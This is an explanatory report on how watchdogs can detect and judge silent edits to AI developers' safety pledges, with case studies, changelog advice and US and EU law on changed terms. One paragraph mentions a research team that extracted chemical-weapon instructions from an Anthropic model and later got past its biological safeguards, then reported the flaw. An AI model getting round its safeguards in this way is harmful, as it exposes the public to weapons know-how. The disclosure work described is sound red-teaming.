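A developer has withdrawn a pledge if it no longer makes the same promise anywhere, the pledge had not expired, and the new text allows something that the old text ruled out. This applies whether or not the developer told anyone about the change.

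Two edits from early 2025 give opposite results:

| Question | Anthropic deletes its White House commitments | Google drops its ban on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pledge stand elsewhere? | yes, in the 2023 text, and in similar form in the Seoul commitments | not in its customer rules or safety framework |
| Had it expired? | Anthropic did not say so | Google did not say so |
| Did the obligation change? | no | yes, a refusal became a promise of oversight |
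| Did conduct change? | little sign of it | the edit alone cannot show this |
| Was anyone told? | no | of the new principles, but not of the lost ban |
| What happened once someone asked? | Anthropic reaffirmed the commitments and later restored the entry | Google pointed to a blog post that did not mention the ban |

Anthropic's edit was silent but did not withdraw the commitments. Google did withdraw a pledge, although it published its new principles openly. It had once acted in line with that pledge when, as EPIC notes, it did not renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven. We can conclude that Google withdrew its promise not to build weapons without showing that it has since built one.

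### False alarms

When a pledge seems to have been deleted, the developer may have moved it, or the copy of the page may be faulty. Google's motto "don't be evil" survived in the last line of its code of conduct, though people think it is gone. The July 2026 text copy of Anthropic's commitments page is faulty because it is missing the page's list.

There seems to be no well-known case of a watchdog publicly accusing an AI developer of deleting a safety pledge when the cause was purely a technical fault. Watchdogs may catch most such faults before publishing. The faults are common enough that Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help "restore failing terms", meaning documents its program can no longer track. The record for such a document has a gap even if the developer never edited the page.

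If a whole list is missing from a saved copy of a page, or the text stops in the middle of a section, the copy is probably incomplete. If one item is missing and the items around it are still there, somebody probably edited the page, since a loading fault rarely removes a single line.

A report that an entry has disappeared from a developer's page is correct even if the developer deleted it by accident. If Anthropic lost its White House entry while tidying the page, the entry was still gone. The accident affects only what readers can infer from the deletion about the company's intentions.

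### Putting the finding to the developer

The best question to ask a developer is whether the promise still holds. Suppose a developer has deleted the sentence "An outside group will test every model before we release it". A reporter could ask, "Will an outside group still test every model before you release it, and where do you say so now?" This is harder to avoid than a question about why the website changed, which a spokesperson can answer by talking about a redesign. It also helps to ask when the company made the edit, whether it meant to, and whether it announced the change anywhere.

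The message should include:

- the addresses of the last capture with the old text and the first with the new text, with their times;
- the full diff;
- a list of the other places where the sender looked for the pledge;
- the sentence that the sender plans to publish about the edit.

The last item lets the developer correct a factual mistake before it spreads. Sending the evidence also removes an excuse for delay, because the press office doesn't have to find the old page.

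How long to wait for the developer's reply depends on how hard the question is. Two working days should be enough for a yes or no about one sentence, and a week for a comparison of two long frameworks. Waiting much longer may not help, as the researchers who wrote to Amazon's press office in 2024 found. A shorter deadline is reasonable if the developer is about to release a model that the old pledge would have covered. The sender should capture the page again just before publication, in case the developer has restored the text.

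A report may still turn out to be wrong. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected one such report. A research team had publicised a way to get chemical weapon instructions out of an Anthropic model despite the company's new safeguards. The commenter pointed out that a footnote in Anthropic's announcement limited those safeguards to biological weapons. A member of the team agreed that they had missed the footnote and apologised for the confusion. The team had later found a way past the biological safeguards too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and had reported it to Anthropic, which fixed it.

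A watchdog that corrects a report should leave the original wording visible, add a dated note at the top saying what was wrong, and tell anyone who repeated the claim. Rewriting the report without a note would itself be a silent edit. If the finding was right and the developer later repaired the page, the watchdog should add an update rather than a correction. The Intercept handled this well in January 2024, when it added OpenAI's second explanation to its article in a dated note.

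### What an answer proves

Developers respond by denying that anything of substance has changed, admitting an error and correcting it, openly defending the edit, or saying nothing.

When a developer denies that it has withdrawn a pledge, as Anthropic did in 2025, it renews the promise in public on a known date, and people can hold it to that later. But the denial doesn't explain why the text disappeared or prove that the company is doing what it promised. The natural next step is to ask the developer to restore the old wording, since it loses nothing by doing so if it still accepts the promise.

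If a developer admits an error and restores the pledge, that is good evidence that it now accepts the pledge. It is weaker evidence that the deletion was an accident, because a company that had removed the pledge on purpose could respond to criticism in the same way. A restoration made before any publicity is more convincing than one made after a week of press coverage. Readers should also compare the restored text with the original, in case it promises less.

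If a developer openly defends an edit as a change of policy, it clearly meant to withdraw the pledge. Anthropic defended version 3.0 of its policy this way. According to Gizmodo, the company said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that it had always planned the policy as a "living document". Such a defence doesn't prove that the stated reasons are good or that they led to the change. Within a few days, for example, OpenAI gave two different explanations for dropping its ban on military use. An edit first made silently also still counts as unannounced, even if the developer later defends it openly.

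A company's silence proves very little about whether it withdrew a pledge. In 2024 Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the seven original signatories of the White House commitments how they were meeting them, and only Inflection failed to reply. Yet Wang and colleagues later found that Inflection and Google were the only companies with published evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, as the commitments required. A report should therefore state that the company "did not answer by" a given date, not that it refused to answer. A reply that avoids the question, such as Google's reference to its blog post, should also be recorded as silence.

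### Should companies be free to revise their pledges?

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about how much blame a developer deserves. The fullest argument was over version 3.0, in which Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause. Karnofsky had led the drafting of that version.

Karnofsky argues that a binding promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the situation correctly, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. His main example is security. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models from theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought it might build such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready in time without a pause, possibly of several years, and he thought a pause by Anthropic alone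 would achieve little.

Anthropic's policy would have forced it to slow down or stop if it had declared that a model had crossed the next danger threshold. Karnofsky also says that, as a side effect, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed it yet. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted the pressure gone.

He therefore argues that if people treat every loosening of a policy as dishonourable, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will promise less in the first place. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how people would react to revisions. He still wants some friction and close scrutiny, and points out that this revision took about a year of work. But he wants people to ask whether the new policy is better, without presuming that a loosened commitment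 is a bad sign.

Karnofsky's statement about the first policy is direct evidence that criticism can make promises more cautious, although it comes from one person who works for the company. More cautious promises may not be a loss, since a modest pledge that a company keeps may be more useful than an ambitious one that it drops when it would have to act on it.

The main reply is that other people had relied on the old promise. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, was responding to Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee who had called the conditions for pausing "very clear". Hubinger's defence was that he had explained what the policy's conditions were and had never said that they would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a case in which a LessWrong user asks whether the site might pass on private messages, and he replies that the privacy policy clearly forbids it. A week later he uses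 a clause that allows him to change the policy, and sends the messages to strangers. He could say that his answer was accurate when he gave it, but the user would rightly feel deceived.

A commenter called aysja accepted that people expected revisions, but thought they expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the pledge to pause. Some people, aysja said, had based career decisions on that pledge. Aysja also used Karnofsky's point about pressure to argue against him. If the prospect of a pause tempted the company to understate risks, aysja argued, outsiders have reason to doubt that it can govern itself, and removing the pause doesn't remove the conflict between safety and profit.

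Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and who had made plans because of it. His objection is fair, and the public evidence only partly answers it. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the safety policy later replaced that assurance as the reason not to worry. This shows that employees used such assurances to justify their work, but Bloom doesn't name a decision he would have made differently.

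The two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. GovAI compared three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. It preferred the third, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk.

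The remaining disagreement is whether a company should be penalized for loosening a promise even when the new policy is better. The critics, who say it should, have the stronger case. A promise that a company can drop without penalty gives nobody a reason to rely on it, and Anthropic benefited from people's reliance while the pledge lasted. But the penalty should be much lighter for an open withdrawal than for a silent one. If announced retreats lead to hostile headlines while silent ones go unnoticed, companies will learn to withdraw pledges silently.

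Karnofsky's argument doesn't support silent edits either. He asks people to judge a revision on its merits, which they can do only if they know about it.

### Judging conduct instead of text

A third view is that attention to wording is misplaced because companies' actions are what matter. Karnofsky leans this way himself when he suggests that outsiders should compare companies' risk reports, not just the text of their policies. Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check companies against their pledges, scoring 16 companies on the White House commitments.

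The researchers took each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

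Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI, with Anthropic second at 80%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The lowest average score was for securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Their other figures support 17%. This commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. Amazon and Google scored above zero but below those three, so they must have earned one each. The total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%.

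These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it, and that the commitments required companies to publish only their reports on new models. A company may also have good reasons to say little about security. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, largely because companies with no audio or image models received the points automatically.

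A score built on public documents can therefore fall when a developer deletes a page, even if nothing else changes. Anthropic was the only company that earned the point for a programme to detect insider threats, because it mentioned one in its security standard. If it had removed that passage before the researchers looked, and the programme appeared in no other document, its score for securing weights would have dropped from 66.7% to 33.3%, and its overall score from 80% to 76.7%.

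An indicator can also miss that a pledge has been narrowed. Anthropic narrowed the insider risks its security standard covers in May 2025, but it would probably have kept the point, since the indicator measures only whether a company has an insider-threat programme.

Anyone who repeats the scoring should therefore save every document that earns a point. If a point later disappears, the researcher can check whether the developer deleted the document or published something that contradicts it. Only a contradiction is evidence that the practice has stopped, but a deletion is a reason to ask the developer whether it continues.

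## How a developer should publish a change

A developer could spare outsiders most of this checking by publishing each revision with nine things:

| Part of the revision | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Version number | people quote different texts under the same title |
| Date of publication | nobody can tell how much notice the developer gave |
| Date of effect | nobody can tell which rules covered a model released around that time |
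| Redline | readers have to trust the developer's summary |
| Changelog that lists weakened obligations first | a retreat gets lost among the improvements |
| Reason for each material change | outsiders have to guess, as they did when Anthropic removed its White House commitments |
| Name of whoever approved it | nobody can tell whether a web editor dropped a promise that the board had made |
| Permanent address for every old version | old links lead to new text |
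| Feed or mailing list | only people who happen to check the page find out |

A changelog shows readers which changes matter, which they can't tell from a redline with 200 marked passages. But changelogs can leave changes out, as Anthropic's have. Readers who also have a redline, which marks every change, can check one against the other.

A developer should give a month's notice before it loosens a rule on its own conduct, so that people who relied on the rule can object before it changes. If it tightens such a rule, it can apply the change the same day.

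Anthropic gives advance notice of some changes but not others. It gave customers 31 days' notice of the usage policy it announced in August 2025, and 35 days' notice of the one it announced in October 2026. But version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped the general pledge to pause, took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also offers to email people about changes to five documents, including the usage policy and the commercial terms, but not the safety framework or the transparency page, where it makes most of its own safety pledges.

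### A bad and a good changelog entry

Suppose that a developer's framework contains the sentence "An outside group will test every model before we release it". The developer changes "every model" to "every model that is more capable than any we have released before". (The example is invented.) A bad entry might read:

> March 2026: We have updated our section on outside testing to make it clearer and to reflect the growth of our testing program.

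Every word of this could be true, but a reader would expect more testing, not less. A good entry might read:

> Version 2.3 was published on 2 March 2026 and takes effect on 6 April 2026. It weakens section 4 by dropping our promise of outside testing for every model. We may now release smaller models that no outside group has tested. It also strengthens section 4 by committing us to name each testing group and publish a summary of its findings within 30 days of release. We changed the policy because outside groups could not keep up with our releases. In November 2025 we released a model before the outside group had finished testing it, which broke our promise in version 2.2. The board approved this version on 24 February 2026. The full text, the redline and version 2.2 are at the addresses below.

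In the good entry, the developer tells readers what it may now do that the old rule prohibited. It also admits that it had already broken that rule, which readers need to know to judge its stated reason for the change.

Anthropic disclosed a similar change in October 2024, when it lengthened the interval between full rounds of safety tests. In the changelog, Anthropic says it moved from three months to six because frequent rounds left teams too little time to improve the tests. On its website, Anthropic adds that it had finished its latest round three days late. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But someone who read only the changelog would not have known that the company was relaxing a deadline it had just missed.

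### What six developers promise about revisions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects the clauses in which developers explain how they will revise their safety frameworks. The table shows those clauses as of December 2025, except Anthropic's, which comes from the July 2026 version of its framework.

| Developer | Who reviews or approves a change | Promise to publish it | Promise of a changelog |
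|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | on or before the date of effect | yes |
| OpenAI | an internal safety group makes a recommendation | none | no |
| Google DeepMind | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | none | no |
| Meta | not stated | none | no |
| Microsoft | its Chief Responsible AI Officer | on adoption, "where appropriate" | no |
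| xAI | not stated | it "intends" to publish updates | no |

None of the six clauses commits a developer to providing a redline of changes or keeping permanent copies of old versions. Even Anthropic promises only to keep the current version on its website. The words "where appropriate" in Microsoft's clause would let the company adopt a change without publishing it. Microsoft also accepts in that clause that scientific advances may make some existing requirements unnecessary.

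Developers sometimes do more than these clauses require. OpenAI published an incomplete list of changes with its April 2025 revision, and Anthropic keeps every version of its framework since 2023 online. Some developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which every update should include a changelog, a version number and a date.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI keep old versions

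Anthropic gives each version of its framework its own web address and lists them all on one page, some with redlines. It has promised to log future changes both on that page and in the framework's changelog, but the two logs don't quite agree for version 3.1. On the web page, Anthropic describes two "minor updates" that it says do not significantly change the substance. In the changelog, it lists three changes, including one to how it uses staff feedback on its risk reports, and says that its new definition of automated AI research "involves some substantive changes". Anthropic could have avoided this discrepancy by writing one entry and copying it to both places.

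The web entry does explain the definition better. It quotes the old phrase about compressing two years of AI progress into one, and says that readers could have taken this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the rate of progress. An outsider can use that explanation to judge whether the company clarified the threshold or moved it.

The archive of Anthropic's transparency page is weaker. It contains only the half-yearly PDFs, with no list of what changed, so it omits any edit that the company made and reversed between copies. If Anthropic restored the White House commitments by June 2025 and saved that half-year's PDF afterwards, the archive would not show the deletion. Software could solve this by automatically saving a copy at every edit.

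OpenAI has a better system for its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, which it first published in May 2024. Since February 2025, it has given each version a web address containing its date and kept the text in a public repository on GitHub, a site that tracks versions of files. Anyone can compare two versions there word by word and subscribe to changes. OpenAI could rewrite the repository's history, but people who had already downloaded a copy could show that it had done so.

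GitHub shows only what changed, so OpenAI still has to explain why. The repository also covers only the Model Spec, which contains rules for models. OpenAI's promises about testing are in a separate PDF, the Preparedness Framework, so the repository doesn't track changes to them.

Among these examples, Anthropic's record of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap is the most informative. The roadmap, which the company introduced with version 3.0 of its framework, lists safety goals, most with deadlines. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the deadline for the first phase of a security research project, Anthropic moved that deadline to 30 September. In its list of updates, Anthropic gives the old and new deadlines and explains that it had shifted resources to a broader security effort. It also says that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, one of the ideas under study,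 would be feasible within one to two years. On the same day, it recorded that it had removed a section on data retention from the page, and gave its reasons.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original wording of each former goal, its status and the date the company removed it. One entry covers a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and took it off the roadmap on 19 October. A reader who noticed that the goal was missing could quickly learn that the company had met it rather than abandoned it. A similar entry on the transparency page in March 2025 would have answered most of the questions about the White House commitments.

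### Typical faults

Even developers that keep archives and changelogs make mistakes that reduce their value:

- The label on an archive link is wrong, as on Anthropic's archive of its transparency page for January to June 2026. Putting the date in the file's name and on its first page would let readers check what they have opened.
- A new PDF replaces the old one at the same address, as happened with OpenAI's o1 system card. Anyone who cited the old file now unknowingly cites the new one. Each version needs its own address, alongside one that always leads to the latest.
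- The date is relative. In a copy of Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, a help article summarising policy changes, the only date is "Updated yesterday". Without the time of the capture, this is useless.
- The same document has two dates. Anthropic's 2025 report to the OECD is dated 22 April on one OECD site, while on another Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 15 April.
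- The changelog only links to another page, as Anthropic's does for version 3.0 of its framework. If the linked post moves or changes, the permanent copy of the framework will no longer explain its largest revision.

### Formal reports that link to editable pages

The last of these faults is more serious in a report to an outside body. Developers that follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct can report on their practices by answering an OECD questionnaire. In its April 2025 report, Anthropic (2025) answered mostly with links to its transparency page, so each edit to that page changes what readers of the report find.

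This has already affected several answers. One question in the questionnaire asks whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic pointed to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" without answering yes or no. By July 2026 the page had no section with that name, and its cybersecurity section did not mention insider threats. A reader who follows the link can't tell what the answer was in 2025.

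The answer on privacy has nearly reversed. In the section the report cites, Anthropic used to state that it did not train on users' inputs by default, but it now lets users opt out of training instead.

Edits can also make an old report look better than it was. When asked what research it was pursuing to reduce socio-economic risks from AI, Anthropic cited a section that now includes a $200 million research fund. It announced the fund in June 2026, 14 months after it filed the report.

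The links are hard to follow. Most lead to the top of the page, so readers have to search for the heading. Anthropic has also since renamed five of the 14 sections that the report cites.

A report for 2025 should describe the company's practices in 2025, even though a developer might reasonably prefer links, which save it from maintaining the same text in two places and give readers current information. Anthropic could have kept the links and added the address of a dated PDF in the questionnaire's boxes for "implementation documentation", which it left empty. The OECD could also solve the problem for every company by capturing each linked page on the day it receives a report. Until it does, anyone who cites such a report should also cite the capture of each linked page closest to the report's date.

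### How large platforms disclose changes

Outsiders can also grade the notice a developer gives. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) covers changes to the American policies of YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok between August and December 2025. It draws the changes from the archive's records and press reports, and uses announcements, news articles and user forums to trace how each platform told people about them. It sorts the changes by how far ahead the platform gave notice, which channel it used, and whether users could consent or opt out.

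The study covers 14 changes:

| Advance notice | Changes, according to the study's tables | Changes, according to its dates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or more | 5 | 4 |
| less than 30 days | 2 | 3 |
| none | 7 | 7 |

The columns differ because the researchers put YouTube's use of machine learning to estimate users' ages in the top group. By their own dates, YouTube gave 15 days' notice, announcing it on 29 July and applying it on 13 August.

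In six of the 14 cases, the platform disclosed the change only in the policy document itself. The researchers' table shows no notice for a seventh case, LinkedIn's use of data for AI training, though their annex mentions an opt-out announced in September 2025. Facebook gave the longest notice, 70 days, before it began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements. It told users by press release, email and a message in the app, but they could not opt out. Only two of the changes, both at LinkedIn, came with an opt-out.

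The researchers chose examples to illustrate different kinds of notice, and two of the 14 took effect outside the study period, so these figures don't show that platforms make half of their changes without warning. Open Terms Archive calls the study preliminary and suggests extending it to more services and countries. It also proposes keeping test accounts on each platform to collect the emails and app messages that users receive.

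The categories work for AI developers too:

| Change | Advance notice | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | 35 days | public post, with email promised |
| Anthropic's safety framework, version 3.0 | none | public post |
| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | none | changelog on the page |
| Anthropic's removal of its White House commitments | none | none |

But the study's categories don't cover what the notice contains. OpenAI's changelog entry of January 2024 counts as a disclosure under them, although it left out the removal of the company's ban on military use. Anyone who uses this method to grade safety pledges should add a fourth question about whether the notice listed each obligation that the developer weakened.

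### Objections from developers

Most of these steps take little staff time. A program can make a redline in seconds, and keeping an old PDF mostly means not deleting it. Anthropic published three revisions of its framework with redlines within eight weeks in the spring of 2026. Sorting the changes into weaker and stronger takes longer, but the people who drafted the revision should already know which promises they loosened. For a page that staff edit every week, the developer could save every version automatically and write entries only for material changes.

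Legal risk is a better objection. If a developer files a change under "Weaker", a regulator or an opponent in court could quote the word as an admission, and a complete archive makes it easy to prove what the company once promised. The developer can instead write "We no longer promise to", which gives readers the same information. The archive adds less risk than it seems to, because outsiders can often get the old text from the Wayback Machine. A vague summary also carries risk, because the company may be accused of misleading people.

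Some developers might respond to this exposure by promising less, as Holden Karnofsky says he would have done with Anthropic's first policy if he had foreseen the criticism. That would be a real loss, but a promise gives the public little protection if the developer makes it only because nobody will be able to prove later that it was made.

Some changes involve details that would help attackers, such as how a company guards its model weights. The developer can withhold those details and still say that it has done so. Anthropic already promises to disclose each redaction in the public versions of its risk reports, and it aims to justify each one briefly.

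Few people will read a long changelog, and a long one can still be incomplete. Anthropic's long changelog of October 2024 left out the change to its ASL-4 promise. Listing the weakened obligations first and putting all the spelling corrections in one line at the end would help more than cutting entries. A few readers are enough, because one reporter or watchdog who reads the top can tell everyone else.

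## Silent changes to terms of service and the law that followed

Most of the law on rewriting an online promise comes from disputes over terms of service, which are older than disputes over AI safety pledges. In February 2009, for example, a consumer blog reported that provisions were missing from Facebook's new terms of service.

### Facebook, Zoom and Adobe

Facebook's terms gave the company a licence to use whatever its members uploaded. Under the old text, the licence would "automatically expire" if a member removed the content, although Facebook could keep archived copies. On 4 February 2009 Facebook deleted that passage. It also listed the section on members' content among those that would still apply after someone closed an account.

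Facebook announced the revision on its blog that day. *Facebook Follies* (Ramasastry, 2009) quotes the company's lawyer as writing that Facebook had combined several documents and "simplified and clarified" them. The lawyer linked to the new terms but did not mention the licence, so the edit to it was silent even though the revision was announced.

The change became news on 15 February, when Consumerist's *Facebook's New Terms Of Service* (2009) compared the new terms with an old copy from a reader. Facebook answered that it had only made the terms match how the site worked, since a message sent to a friend stays in the friend's inbox after the sender leaves. That was true of messages, but the old terms already let Facebook keep copies, and the deletion covered photos and all other content too. Ozer pointed out in *Facebook's Latest About-Face* (2009) that the new terms could have given Facebook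 a permanent licence, even if the company never abused it.

About 130,000 people joined a protest group. On 18 February Facebook returned to its September 2008 terms, according to Scientific American's *Facebook does an about face--sort of--on its new terms of use*. It did so hours before the privacy group EPIC planned to file a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency (EPIC, 2009).

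In March 2023, the video meeting company Zoom rewrote its terms to give itself a broad licence to use customers' content for purposes that included machine learning and artificial intelligence. Few people noticed until 6 August, when the technology site Stack Diary wrote about the clause and customers began to worry that private calls would become training data. The next day Zoom added a promise not to train its AI on audio, video or chat without consent. The promise didn't specify whose consent counted, and whoever ran a meeting could agree on behalf of everyone in it. On 11 August Zoom replaced the promise with an unconditional statement that it does not use such content to train its own or anyone else's AI models.

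Adobe, which makes Photoshop, added to its terms in February 2024 that it might access users' content "through both automated and manual methods". Users reacted in early June, when Adobe made them accept a notice before they could go on working. Artists and film-makers took it to mean that Adobe would inspect unreleased work or train AI on it. Adobe published the changed passages with the additions highlighted, but this did little to calm people, partly because the lines on machine learning that worried them predated the changes. On 18 June, Adobe promised in new terms not to train generative AI on customers' content, except work submitted to its stock image marketplace.

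Facebook, Zoom and Adobe all backed down within two weeks of the first bad publicity, and Zoom and Adobe ended up making more specific promises than they had before. People discovered these edits in much the same way as they discover edits to safety pledges, and the companies also called their changes clarifications, as OpenAI did in January 2024. But the people who complained about Facebook, Zoom and Adobe were customers who were worried about their own photos, calls and drawings, and they could threaten to leave. Most customers of an AI developer have no such reason to complain when it drops a promise to test its models.

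### The FTC and retroactive changes

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

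The leading case, from 2004, concerns Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Gateway told parents in its privacy policy that it did not sell, rent or loan their personal information without explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with their children's age ranges and sex. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed it to give names, addresses and phone numbers to "reputable companies", and it kept renting out the older data until 1 July.

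FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) contains three charges, and each concerns a different wrong:

- Gateway broke its promise when it rented out data without consent. This was deceptive, and it would have been so if Gateway had never edited the policy.
- Gateway applied the new policy to data that parents had handed over under the old one. This was unfair.
- Gateway had promised to notify customers of material changes, and then posted the new policy without any sign of what had changed or that anything had. This was deceptive too.

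Under the settlement, Gateway had to get customers' active consent before sharing any data it had collected before 20 June 2003. It also had to get consent before applying any future material change to data it had already collected, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004). The FTC's head of consumer protection summed up the principle as "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway also paid $4,608, all it had earned from the rentals.

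The FTC extended the idea in a 2023 case against the genetic testing company 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene. In 2020 the company had posted privacy policies that let it share customers' health and genetic data with more types of third parties, and it applied them to existing customers without notifying them. The company never carried out the wider sharing, but the FTC charged it with unfairness for posting the policies, according to the agency's *Vitagene, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2023). The FTC says the final order required the company to pay $75,000 and get customers' consent before sharing any health data.

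Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. A judge might have asked how a policy the company never used could have injured anyone.

### The warning of February 2024

In February 2024, FTC staff applied these cases to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, warning that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. They wrote that AI companies want more data and might loosen their privacy policies to get it from their own users. Doing this and telling people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" may be unlawful, they said. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late and pointed to a change Google had made in July 2023.

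Despite its broader title, the warning concerns only changes that affect customers' data and are both hidden and retroactive. A company that announces a looser policy and applies it only to new data faces much less legal risk. Anthropic did roughly this in August 2025, when it began to train on the chats of users who did not opt out. It told users beforehand, asked them to choose, and limited the change to new or resumed chats. Resumed chats are the part of the change most like Gateway's, because they can contain messages typed under the old promise.

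The post was apparently still on the FTC's website on 30 May 2026, the date of a stored copy. The agency had removed at least three other AI posts by the staff of its former chair, Lina Khan, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Since this post could be removed too, anyone who wants to cite the warning may want to check the live page and save a capture. A staff blog post does not bind the courts or the FTC's current leaders, so the cases behind it carry more weight.

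The FTC has continued to enforce privacy promises. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over an allegation that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company. The FTC accused OkCupid of breaking its policy, not of rewriting it, so the case does not show whether the agency would still bring an unfairness charge like the one against Gateway. FTC commissioner Meador said at a privacy conference that spring that any future cases would depend on the facts and on details such as a misrepresentation or a material omission, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* (2026).

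### Contract terms that users never saw

Customers can also argue that a new term does not bind them because nobody told them about it. The starting point for this argument is *Douglas v US District Court* (2007), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone contract and posted a revised version on its website. The revision added charges, banned class actions and sent disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, so he had no need to visit the site, and he kept using the service for four years. When he sued over the charges, Talk America relied on the arbitration clause.

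The court held that a revised contract is only an offer, and that a customer cannot accept an offer without knowing about it. Customers have no duty to keep checking a company's website for changes. In a footnote, the judges added that Douglas would have had to check every day and compare "every word" with his existing contract, a comparison that watchdogs make with a diff program.

Ramasastry argued in 2009 that Facebook's new terms would probably have failed under this ruling. She also thought direct notice might not have been enough, because Facebook had persuaded people to share their photos under the old terms. In her view, a change that applied only to new material might pass.

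*Douglas* left open whether a customer accepts new terms by using a service after proper notice. In March 2026 the same court said yes in a case about Tile, which sells tracking devices. Tile had emailed its users under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy", with a link and a date after which continued use would count as agreement. One plaintiff found the email in a spam folder months later, and another never saw it. Both had used the app after the date, and the court held them to the new arbitration clause.

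The court did not require the email to mention arbitration, because notice need not "discuss every revision". By that standard, a summary that leaves out the most important change can still bind customers. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the court said a mass email would not always be enough. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, criticises the judges for not asking what Tile's earlier terms said about amendments.

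A week later a federal court in Colorado reached a mixed result on Photobucket, an old photo-hosting service. In 2024 Photobucket had emailed people with dormant accounts to ask whether they wanted to keep them. Anyone who clicked, even to delete an account, met new terms that let the company use their photos to extract biometric data for AI. According to Eric Goldman's blog's *Photobucket’s Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, the court ruled as follows:

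| User | Last use of the site | Bound by the 2024 terms? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce | 2014 | no | leaving photos on the site is not "continued use" |
| Cumming | 2013 or earlier | no | the same |
| Ms. Hughes | 2011 or earlier | yes | the 2006 terms told her to check the site for changes, and she did not opt out |

The decision on Ms. Hughes is hard to reconcile with *Douglas*, since it implies that someone should keep reading a website's terms 13 years after she stopped using it. Pierce's terms had also included an instruction to review them regularly. One difference is that Ms. Hughes admitted receiving emails about the change.

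In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in an employment case. Thermo Fisher had sent an employee four emails about an arbitration agreement and treated him as having agreed because he did not opt out within 45 days. Its records did not show that he had opened any of the emails. The court held that "silence alone does not constitute assent", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Tile's users, by contrast, had kept using an app after a notice explaining what continued use would mean.

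### Notice in the European Union

European law sets out duties that American courts have mostly worked out case by case. Three sets of rules matter, each protecting a different group.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 14 | users of online intermediaries, such as social networks and hosting services | inform them of any significant change to the terms |
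| Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, Article 3 | businesses that sell to consumers through an online platform | notify them at least 15 days before a change takes effect |
| Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 | consumers | avoid terms that create a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith |

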